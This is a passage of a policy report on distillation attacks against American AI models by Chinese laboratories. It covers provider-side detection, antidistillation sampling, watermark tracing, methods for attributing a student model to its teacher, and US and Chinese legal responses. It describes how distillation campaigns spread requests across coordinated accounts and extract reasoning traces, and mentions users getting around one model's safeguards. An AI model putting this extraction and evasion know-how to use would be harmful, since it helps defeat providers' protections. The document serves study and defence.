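When measuring what the teacher added, evaluators can easily forget to subtract the score of the copy trained on replacement data. Suppose the base model scores 20 on a hacking test, the copy trained on replacement data scores 45, and the copy trained on teacher data scores 50 (invented figures). Comparing the last copy with the base model would credit the teacher with 30 points, when it had added only 5. Evaluators could also use the same two copies to test whether safeguards pass to the student, by counting refusals before and after training.

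An originating state could run this test without China's help. The weights of several Chinese models are public, the state's own firms can supply the teacher's outputs, and a fine-tuning set of a million long answers costs about $200,000 at Claude Opus prices. The test should include a student trained only on harmless programming answers, because distillers mostly collect those. It would show how much dangerous skill a teacher's outputs can pass to a student, but not how much they passed to K3 or Qwen.

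To find out what a student model gained from American models' text, someone would need the developer's training records or a second training run by the developer. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro with and without security data and published both scores. It could run the same comparison with and without text from American models.

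## Whether distillation can be detected, blocked or proved

Nobody can make Moonshot run that comparison, so its accusers have to rely on outside evidence. A provider can see the requests that reach its API, and anyone can examine a model's weights once the developer has published them. The weights are more useful for showing that a developer trained on the provider's outputs, but by then the model is already public, so the requests are more useful for stopping a campaign.

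### What a provider can see

A single request rarely reveals distillation. Anthropic published an approximation of a typical distillation prompt, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with transparent reasoning. Many honest customers want the same thing. The company says it looks instead for tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow skill. It also uses software to look for attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing can link accounts that look ordinary individually. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to compare each account's payments with its usage, and to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

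*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector* is a published example of judging requests in groups. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests get similar numbers. It then compares a batch of new requests with a stock of past requests that the provider trusts, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

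MMD² = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the trusted stock) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

The result is close to zero if both sets contain the same mix of requests, and grows as the mixes diverge. The provider sets the alarm threshold using ordinary traffic alone, so it needs no examples of distillation. The detector worked on fourteen pairings of distillation and ordinary traffic, including batches that mixed several users. But it measures only how unusual a batch is, so a hospital that starts summarising 100,000 patient records would also look unusual.

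Providers add identity checks and exchange information. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says false accounts exploited most. It also shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. A campaign that runs across several services looks small on each one, and providers can see its full size only by pooling their records. The agencies therefore want companies that pass requests on to several providers to join the exchange too.

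Many providers also hide their models' reasoning traces or show only summaries, and Anthropic has recently concentrated on this defence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, describes a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning tokens.

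Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the count would also fall if some distillers moved to accounts that its software misses. Still, Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models suggests that at least part of the fall is real. Even a 99% cut might leave a large distiller with enough data. It would reduce Alibaba's exchanges, roughly estimated at 302 billion tokens, to about 3 billion, not far below the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its smaller models.

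In its October post, Anthropic also accused Zhipu of distilling the hacking skills of leading American models while developing a new model of its own, a more serious charge than most earlier ones. Hacking was not among the targets listed in Anthropic's February report or the agencies' advisory. If the charge is right, at least one distiller directly targeted a weapons-relevant skill.

### One flag in five

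Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. Its software flags 99% of the distillers and, by mistake, 1% of everyone else (all of these figures are invented). It correctly flags 24,750 accounts. It also flags 99,750 of the 9,975,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in five is right. In general,

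share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of accounts that belong to distillers, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Because π is so small here, f matters much more than d:

| Invented case | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 24,750 | 99,750 | 20% |
| 0.1% false alarms | 24,750 | 9,975 | 71% |
| 1% false alarms, then a second independent check with the same error rates | about 24,500 | about 1,000 | 96% |

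The last row shows why providers combine traffic patterns with payment records and reports from other firms, but the checks have to be independent. A university laboratory that sends many similar prompts from many student accounts might fail tests for both repetition and coordination for the same innocent reason.

Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to accounts or requests. If it refers to requests, a customer who sends 1,000 a day could have up to one wrongly blocked each day. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic may charge for a wrongly blocked request even though it goes unanswered. The false-alarm rate also doesn't measure how many distillers go undetected.

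These mistakes matter more as the penalties grow. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Honest customers who lose an account can complain, but those who secretly get worse answers can't, because they don't know it is happening.

### Spoiling the text for a student

The agencies nevertheless recommend secretly giving worse answers. When companies suspect distillation, they should "subtly alter responses" so that the distiller gains less from the text, according to the agencies. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, which was designed for models that show their reasoning traces.

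The provider doesn't know which student model the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. It chooses a test, such as a set of mathematics problems, and measures the proxy's loss on it. For every token the teacher could write next, the provider wants to know whether training on that token would make the proxy better or worse at the test. Training the proxy on each token in the vocabulary to find out would take far too long.

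Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. The provider calculates once, in advance, the direction g in which a change to the proxy's weights θ raises its loss fastest. It makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts its weights by a tiny amount ε in that direction, which gives a slightly worse proxy. At each step, it then compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to every token:

Δ(token) = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε

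If the worse copy favours a token more than the original does, Δ is positive, and a student that trains on the token moves towards the worse copy. At a temperature of 1, the teacher picks its next token with probability proportional to

p_teacher(token) × exp(λ Δ(token))

where λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the teacher would write "so" with probability 0.6 and "thus" with probability 0.4, and λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "thus" (invented numbers). The probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. A reader would notice nothing, but thousands of such choices add up in the training data. With a larger λ the bonus can outweigh the teacher's judgement. A λΔ of 8 multiplies a token's weight by almost 3,000, enough to put absurd words into the text.

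In the published examples, the traces become less coherent as the setting gets stronger. At a mild setting, where the teacher solved 82% of the problems, a trace about a girl saving for a wallet reads normally until it calls her "Stingy Betty". At a stronger setting, where the teacher solved about 71%, a trace about a painter's sales is interrupted by a statement that the model handles only a certain kind of software request, but the correct answer follows. Where the teacher solved 28%, long stretches are nonsense in a mixture of English and Chinese.

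The student lost more than the teacher, ending up worse at mathematics than before distillation while the teacher still scored 70%. When Savani and colleagues simply made the teacher's choices more random, they had to lower its accuracy to 20% to get the same effect. A drop to 70% is still a serious loss for honest customers, who pay for the best answers the model can give.

Later work tries to reduce that drawback. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that a correct final answer can hide incoherent reasoning, and aims to keep the reasoning fluent. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each reasoning trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace after the teacher has produced it, so the teacher's answers don't change, and reports success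 against students of up to 32 billion parameters. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) casts doubt on how long such protection lasts. The students in these tests were also far smaller than Kimi K3, which is almost 90 times the size of the largest.

The choice of test is the part most relevant to a weapons-assistance ban. Savani and colleagues used mathematics, but a provider can choose any skill it can measure. In principle, it could try to spoil a student model's hacking and leave most of its other abilities alone. That would probably be difficult because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming, and a method that spoiled both would hurt every honest programmer flagged by mistake. A provider that hides its traces would also have to alter the answers. If only one flag in five were right, four out of five accounts that received spoiled answers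 would belong to honest customers.

### Marks that a student picks up

A provider can instead mark its text and look for the mark later in a suspected student. The usual kind of watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to determine a random-looking "green list" of perhaps a quarter of the vocabulary. The teacher's software slightly raises the logits of the green tokens before the teacher picks the next token. The list changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. Ordinary text contains about 25 per 100 tokens, and the probability that a 100-token passage would contain 50 or more by chance is below one in ten million.

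Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a student trained on such text also comes to favor green tokens slightly. They had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned a Llama 1 model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text. They then fed watermarked text through the student and checked how often its predicted next token was green.

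The preference is too weak to show up in a short passage, so the test needs a lot of text. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 predictions. About 56,250 of them would be green by chance, give or take roughly 200. If the student's rate were 26% (an invented figure) instead of 25%, there would be 2,250 extra green predictions, about eleven times the usual variation.

How little watermarked training data the test can detect depends on what the provider knows. The table gives the share of the student's fine-tuning data that had to be watermarked, with the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the student had never trained on watermarked text:

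| What the provider has | Student's weights are public | Student can only be queried |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text the distiller collected | 1% (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (p below 10⁻¹⁰) |
| No record of which text the distiller collected | 5% (p below 10⁻⁵) | about 10% (p below 10⁻⁵) |

Developers who publish their weights thus make this test easier to run on their own models. On students that had never seen watermarked text, the p-values averaged 0.46 with access to the weights and 0.42 without, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give. But a careless version of the test can falsely implicate an innocent model. When Sander and colleagues queried innocent models with watermarked prompts and also counted tokens that followed a sequence already present in the prompt, the average p-value fell below 10⁻³⁰, which would look like overwhelming proof if reported alone.

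*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) makes the mark easier for a student to pick up, using an idea similar to antidistillation sampling. In 100 trials on school mathematics problems, it distinguished marked students from unmarked ones better than the green-list method did, while the teacher's accuracy was about the same under both (67% and 66%). Its p-value sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, so a test with a threshold of 0.001 should wrongly flag at most one unmarked model in a thousand.

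Researchers have also found that a teacher model's traits can pass to a student without any deliberate mark. In a 2025 paper, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained a student on what was left. The student then sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. This effect, called subliminal learning, might seem to offer a way to trace a student's teacher.

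Subliminal learning, the transfer of a teacher model's preferences to its student, is probably too fragile to prove distillation. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals, using the same open model as teacher and student. The effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights (LoRA) and vanished when they trained all the weights. A test that fails whenever a developer trains all its model's weights would be little use against Moonshot or Alibaba. The effect also depended on the opening instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instructions as in training and in 12.9% when tested with none, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues measured how strongly preferences transferred but did not test a detector, so the error rate of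 using this method to accuse a developer is unknown.

### Resemblance to a teacher

If the teacher's text carried no mark, an outsider can still check whether the student resembles the teacher. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried two measures of this in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. In one, a language model rated how similar other models' answers were to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus both scored 4.05, while Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 3.74 and 3.63.

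The other measure used adversarial prompts to test whether models would claim to be another developer's. By the strict count, DeepSeek-V3 did so 25% of the time, the untuned version of Meta's largest Llama model in the test 29%, and the version Meta had trained to follow instructions 8%. False claims of identity may therefore depend more on whether the developer corrected them than on where the training data came from.

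Lee and colleagues had people check the grading and found that about 96 to 100% of the false identity claims in the strict count were graded correctly. Nobody knows how often such claims result from distillation, because the developers' training data is private. Similarity rose when they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, but it could also rise for other reasons.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tested whether they could match students to known teachers. They trained copies of the small, old GPT-2 model on the outputs of five teachers. Similarity of wording identified the right teacher barely more often than guessing. Grammar worked better, because students tended to copy the sequences of word types that their teacher used often, such as an article followed by an adjective, a noun and a verb. A classifier based on sequences of four word types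 found the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. However, it had to choose one of the five even if the real teacher was another model.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces the origins of individual sentences in a student model's reasoning, but identifies the teacher only "to some extent". It leaves open how to separate the contributions of several teachers, and the American agencies allege distillation from more than one.

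The best results so far come from comparing a model with its own earlier version. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how well each version predicts a candidate teacher's text:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the later version

Suppose the loss on Claude's text fell from 1.8 to 1.2 between versions and the loss on GPT's text fell from 1.1 to 0.9 (invented numbers). Claude is the more likely teacher, because the loss fell by 0.6 on its text and by 0.2 on GPT's. The later version predicts GPT's text better than Claude's only because GPT's text is easier to predict.

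When Rawat and colleagues knew that one of the candidates was the teacher, this method picked the right one for all 19 students they had trained themselves and for seven published students of DeepSeek's R1. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. Deciding whether a model had any of the candidates as its teacher was harder:

| Test | Correct decisions | Innocent models wrongly accused |
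|---|---|---|
| New student, familiar teacher | 63 of 76 | 0 of 19 |
| New teacher | 46 of 76 | 5 of 19 |
| Published students of R1 | 26 of 28 | 0 of 7 |

The middle row is closest to an investigation of a new closed model. In that row, the test wrongly flagged about a quarter of the models it should have cleared. The test also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's traces and used only its final answers, the method could not identify the teacher of any of the seven students. A provider that hides its traces makes distillation harder but may also lose the best evidence that it happened.

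The same method gives suggestive results for the models in dispute. R1 appeared closest to two earlier reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. It also seemed to share o1's tendency to use unusual characters, but the gap on that test was about thirteen times as large as for students that Rawat and colleagues had trained on o1's outputs. Stronger distillation does not easily explain that difference. It may reflect the reference model, a much older and smaller DeepSeek model that could differ from R1 in many ways. DeepSeek's published base version of V3 would be a better reference, because R1 started from it.

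Such a test can easily mislead, as the results for OpenAI's own gpt-oss show. Its most likely teachers appeared to be DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, but Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier version of the model, so they used the outdated GPT-2, and they warn against drawing conclusions. OpenAI employs one of them, helped fund the work and accuses DeepSeek of distillation, which makes their caution about R1 somewhat more credible.

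### Innocent routes to a match

A real trace of Claude in a Chinese model would still not show that its developer had collected outputs from Claude. People post chatbot answers on websites, and a developer that gathers web pages for pre-training gathers those too. DeepSeek says this is how OpenAI's text got into V3. Sander and colleagues also mention that workers paid by a developer to write examples may have ChatGPT write them.

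Public datasets are a more concentrated source of model outputs. Anyone can train on ChatGPT conversations that users have posted online, as Gudibande and colleagues did in 2023. A dataset's origins can also be hard to trace. Rawat and colleagues describe a programming model trained on text from several reasoning models, with prompts written by OpenAI's o3-mini. If someone else trains on that model's answers, it is unclear which of the earlier models counts as the teacher.

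Traces may also pass through several generations of students. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that students can learn to write watermarked text, so a developer who trains on their outputs could pick up a watermark without using the original teacher. For instance, if Kimi K2.5 carried traces of Claude, the American laboratory Thinking Machines might have passed them to Inkling by training it on Kimi's text. An adversary could also forge a company's watermark to damage its reputation, according to the same study.

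Release dates can rule out some of these routes. If the teacher came out only a few weeks before the student, its text had little time to spread across the web or into public datasets. An innocent route is much more plausible if the teacher had already been popular for a year.

### Bessent's watermarks

On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models, in remarks quoted by Fedasiuk. If he meant this literally, it would be the strongest evidence in the dispute. Sander and colleagues have shown that such a finding is technically possible, and Google has said it watermarks text in its Gemini app.

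To support the claim, Bessent would have had to name a provider that watermarked its text before the Chinese developers trained their models. Somebody with the secret key would then have had to test the weights and publish the p-values, along with results for models that could not have learned the mark. His remark included none of this. According to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), he said on the same day he made the claim that the administration would investigate whether Chinese models had been distilled from American ones. The trade researcher Zhou Mi told the newspaper that the American accusations reflected anxiety about China's progress, which doesn't answer the technical question either.

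The claim about "many" models needs particular care. If investigators tested each of 20 Chinese models against each of 10 American teachers, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per test (invented figures), they would expect two matches from the 200 tests even if every developer were innocent.

Bessent may have been using the word "watermark" loosely. On 3 October he told Axios that Kimi thinks it is Claude, according to Sina's *美财长污蔑中国AI模型窃取美国模型* (2026). A model's output identifying it as Claude is not a watermark, and untuned Llama's 29% shows that such output proves little. The Treasury may hold better evidence, but Bessent's public statements don't support his claim.

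### What would settle a case

An outside inspector would need records from both companies, because neither has the whole story:

| Question | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Who collected the outputs? | Dated requests and answers, with account and payment records | The provider and any resellers |
| Did the developer train on them? | The training data and logs, with copies of the model saved before and after | The developer |
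| Do those records belong to the published model? | A repeat of part of the training that reproduces the saved weights | The developer |
| Could the text have arrived another way? | Purchase records, and the sources and dates of public datasets | The developer and its suppliers |

The most persuasive evidence would be long answers that appear word for word in both the provider's logs and the developer's training data. Suppose a model would repeat each token of a 1,000-token answer with probability 0.7 (an invented figure). It would write the same answer twice with probability 0.7¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁵, so the two copies must have a common source. If the provider had sent that answer to only one account, the inspector would know which account it came from. But the developer might have bought the answer from a reseller that sells its customers' logs, so showing that the developer trained on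 it would not by itself prove that the developer had opened a false account.

The inspector should work with the published weights and not with the developer's online service, which might pass requests on to another company's model.

Even if the developer refused to open its records, a provider that planned ahead could build a fairly strong case. It could watermark the text it sends to a suspected group of accounts with a key used for nobody else, and deposit the key and a list of the accounts with a neutral laboratory. Once the suspected student model's weights were released, the laboratory would test them for that key, for several unused keys and for the provider's general key. It would run the same tests on models released before the suspicious traffic began. If only the special key matched, and only in the new model, the watermark would be unlikely to have come from web pages or ordinary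 public datasets. It could still have come from resold logs or from other models trained on the same text.

Either kind of proof would show that the developer trained on the provider's text, but not that a dangerous skill came from that text. Showing where the skill came from would still require the comparison described in the previous section.

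## What American and Chinese law reaches

Even if a provider could prove that its model had been distilled, it would still need a law against distillation. Such a law can apply to the closed model's outputs, the training of the student model, or the release of the student's weights. Most American measures apply to the outputs, the newest apply to the chips that Chinese firms train on, and almost none apply to the release.

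| Instrument | Whom it binds | Where it stands | What it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' terms of service | Customers | In force | Outputs and training |
| Memorandum NSTM-4 | American agencies | In effect since 23 April 2026 | Outputs |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Foreign distillers and sellers of accounts | Through one House committee | Outputs |
| Entity List | Firms that supply listed companies | In force; known listings rest on other grounds | Training, by way of chips |
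| Rule on overseas computing | Suppliers of computing power to Chinese firms | In force since 19 November 2026 | Training |
| June order on two Anthropic models | Anthropic | Lifted on 1 July 2026 | Outputs |
| China's draft export catalogue | Chinese exporters | Comments closed on 15 November 2026 | Probably release |
| China's manufacturing policy | Nobody | Published in January 2026 | Training, which it encourages |
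| Compute thresholds | Developers of very large models | In force in California and the EU; New York's due in January 2027 | Release |

### Who owns an answer

A provider's best claim is usually for breach of contract. According to the Reuters review in AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. Reuters also reports that distillation itself is not illegal.

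A provider's contractual ban on distillation binds a laboratory that opened accounts under false names, but not one that bought a reseller's logs, because only the first accepted the contract. Courts may also refuse to enforce the ban. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts in bulk. The judge reasoned that X was trying to give itself something like a copyright in text that belonged to its users. A distiller could make the same argument against a provider.

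The provider has little copyright of its own to enforce against a distiller. American copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and no human wrote Claude's answer. The large providers' terms also generally assign the outputs to the customer. A Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture in 2023, but gave it to the person who had written the prompts. On that reasoning, any copyright in the answers would belong to the distiller. Copyright also covers only the wording of the answers, not the skill a distiller wants to copy.

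Trade-secret law fits a little better. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A closed model's weights should qualify, but a distiller never obtains them and uses only the model's answers, which are available to anyone who pays. The Act also expressly permits reverse engineering, which fairly describes learning how a model behaves by questioning it. But it treats misrepresentation as an improper means, so a distiller's use of accounts opened under false identities would help the provider's case.

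A provider's most useful precedent is probably *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), about a website that offered insurance quotes to the public. An appeals court held that the quotes might still be a trade secret in bulk, and that using a robot to collect more of them than a person could might be improper. Ryan Fedasiuk's argument that millions of conversations are collectively a secret depends on the same idea. But the robot copied part of a database, while a student model contains no part of its teacher's weights.

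CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) describes who ultimately owns the data in AI systems as a fraught question. American laboratories have little reason to press for a clear answer, because they trained their own models on other people's writing.

### The memorandum and the bill

NSTM-4, the White House memorandum of April, is addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies and took effect immediately, according to Digital Policy Alert. It promises only shared information, coordination and best practices, and creates no offence or penalty. Uren adds that the State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with their host governments and sent Beijing a formal protest.

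AI laboratories that share information about distillation risk breaking antitrust law, because they are competitors. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the laboratories told each other. Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue a joint statement, like the one that cleared the sharing of cybersecurity information in 2014, followed by statutory protection.

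The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would add penalties. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as its sponsors introduced it on 15 April, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The querying must also meet one of three conditions:

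- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model.

Any one of these is enough, so the bill would cover the customer described earlier, who pays full price under a real name and breaks only the provider's terms, but only if that customer is foreign. The penalties apply to "entities of concern", which the bill defines as foreign persons or entities. A French laboratory that distilled Claude against Anthropic's terms would qualify, but xAI would not.

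The bill also makes proof easier, because officials would not need the developer's training records. They may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, coordination and concentration on particular skills, and from how their timing fits the development of another model. Anthropic described roughly the same signs in February.

If the bill passed, the State Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had conducted such attacks or sold the accounts used in them, and would then publish their names. A committee of agencies would have to vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but only for attacks after the assessment is complete, so the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not by themselves require a vote. The president could freeze the American assets of firms identified for those earlier campaigns, but would not have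 to.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would create work for about five full-time employees, cost $35 million through 2031, and expose very few additional people or companies to penalties.

According to the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA, critics say terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary and change. They would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which is close to Fedasiuk's test. They also want a public summary of the evidence behind every name on the list. As introduced, the bill forbids the State Department from publishing a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission, so a company on the list might never see the evidence against it.

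The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and Just Security thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first. A less ambitious bipartisan bill from October would have the federal standards institute, NIST, help companies counter distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

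H.R. 8283 does not restrict publishing a student model or stop Americans from downloading one. Freezing a laboratory's assets might affect its American users indirectly, and Just Security warns of hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Those firms could defend themselves by citing the sanctions statute's exemption for "informational materials", which might cover published weights. The exemption helped TikTok and its users in court in 2020.

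### Blacklists and borrowed chips

An Entity List entry restricts a company's suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes a typical entry, under which anyone who wants to send the company an item covered by American export rules needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The listing makes American chips hard to buy, but it does not stop the company from querying Claude through a reseller, training on the answers or publishing the resulting model.

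Two of the seven firms in Anthropic's September report were already on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang and Zhipu in January 2025 over military research. If Anthropic is right, Zhipu ran millions of exchanges through Claude about eighteen months after it was listed. Zhipu has also kept publishing its GLM models for anyone to download.

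Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek before the administration held off in June. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government had still not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of the risk that they would divert chips, not because of distillation. One of them, Speedmatrix, had reportedly operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre.

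The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule of 19 November extended American controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres now requires a licence. The rule applies whether or not a company distils, so the government doesn't have to prove where training data came from.

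The same Reuters article gives the first estimates of how much such measures delay Chinese laboratories. People familiar with the matter said that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person attributed part of the delay to American companies' defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. The sources are anonymous, and a laboratory under sanctions may exaggerate its difficulties or hide them. Still, the account supports the view that American models' outputs and the chips both matter, and fits the expectation that losing them slows Chinese laboratories without stopping them.

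### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, going further than any measure against distillers. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence for something the general rules don't cover. The letter came after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign.

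In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration dropped it before companies had to comply. That makes it doubtful that the June letter was, as Mills says, the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The letter's effect was new, though, because customers lost access to models already on sale.

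*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after nineteen days in which neither distillers nor honest customers could use them. The government had needed no evidence about who was distilling. Answers already saved remained just as useful for training. A state that wanted to keep a single skill from spreading would have to act before the model went on sale, since a few thousand good examples may be enough to teach it.

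The US government has since moved towards reviewing AI models before release, but its legal authority to do so is uncertain. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Just Security points out that the order creates no mandatory licensing and could not have done so without a statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August without publishing it. Conner writes that it is still unknown which models the framework covers, so the public cannot tell whether it would apply to an American company's distilled model.

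The US government's power is weakest over open weights. American export rules generally don't apply to software and technology that are already published, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can work only at chokepoints. One chokepoint is the moment before publication, but the Constitution may protect the act of publishing. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. If they do, a rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing would be a prior restraint, which American courts seldom allow. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate such models. The United States can therefore act faster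 as an originating state than as a releasing state.

### China's draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 version. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence.

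According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. It cites the danger to critical infrastructure and to defence and government systems. This is the closest either country's law comes to the hacking part of a weapons-assistance ban. The biomedical additions that Reuters describes concern the ownership of gene and cell therapies, not help with pathogens.

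Whether publishing weights counts as an export decides how much the draft could do about distilled models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out the commerce ministry's explanation:

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Deployment abroad of a model that contains restricted technology | Inside the controls |
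| Weights or papers already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source exports | Simplified licensing |

The promise of simplified licences makes sense only if the ministry regards at least some open releases as exports. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, six days after the draft, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. This also suggests that the ministry regards some open releases as exports. However, China's general regulations define a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free download doesn't clearly fit any of these. The better reading is that new releases of listed technology will count as exports and existing ones won't.

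It is less clear which models contain listed technology. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is good at exploiting software flaws, but Moonshot built it as a general model. It is not covered if "vulnerability-discovery tools" means only products made for that purpose. The term could also mean any model that can find vulnerabilities, but that would cover most strong programming models and make it hard to believe the ministry's statement that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Still, the ministry mentioned "systems capable of autonomously generating and modifying malicious software" when it explained its aims, which favours the wider reading.

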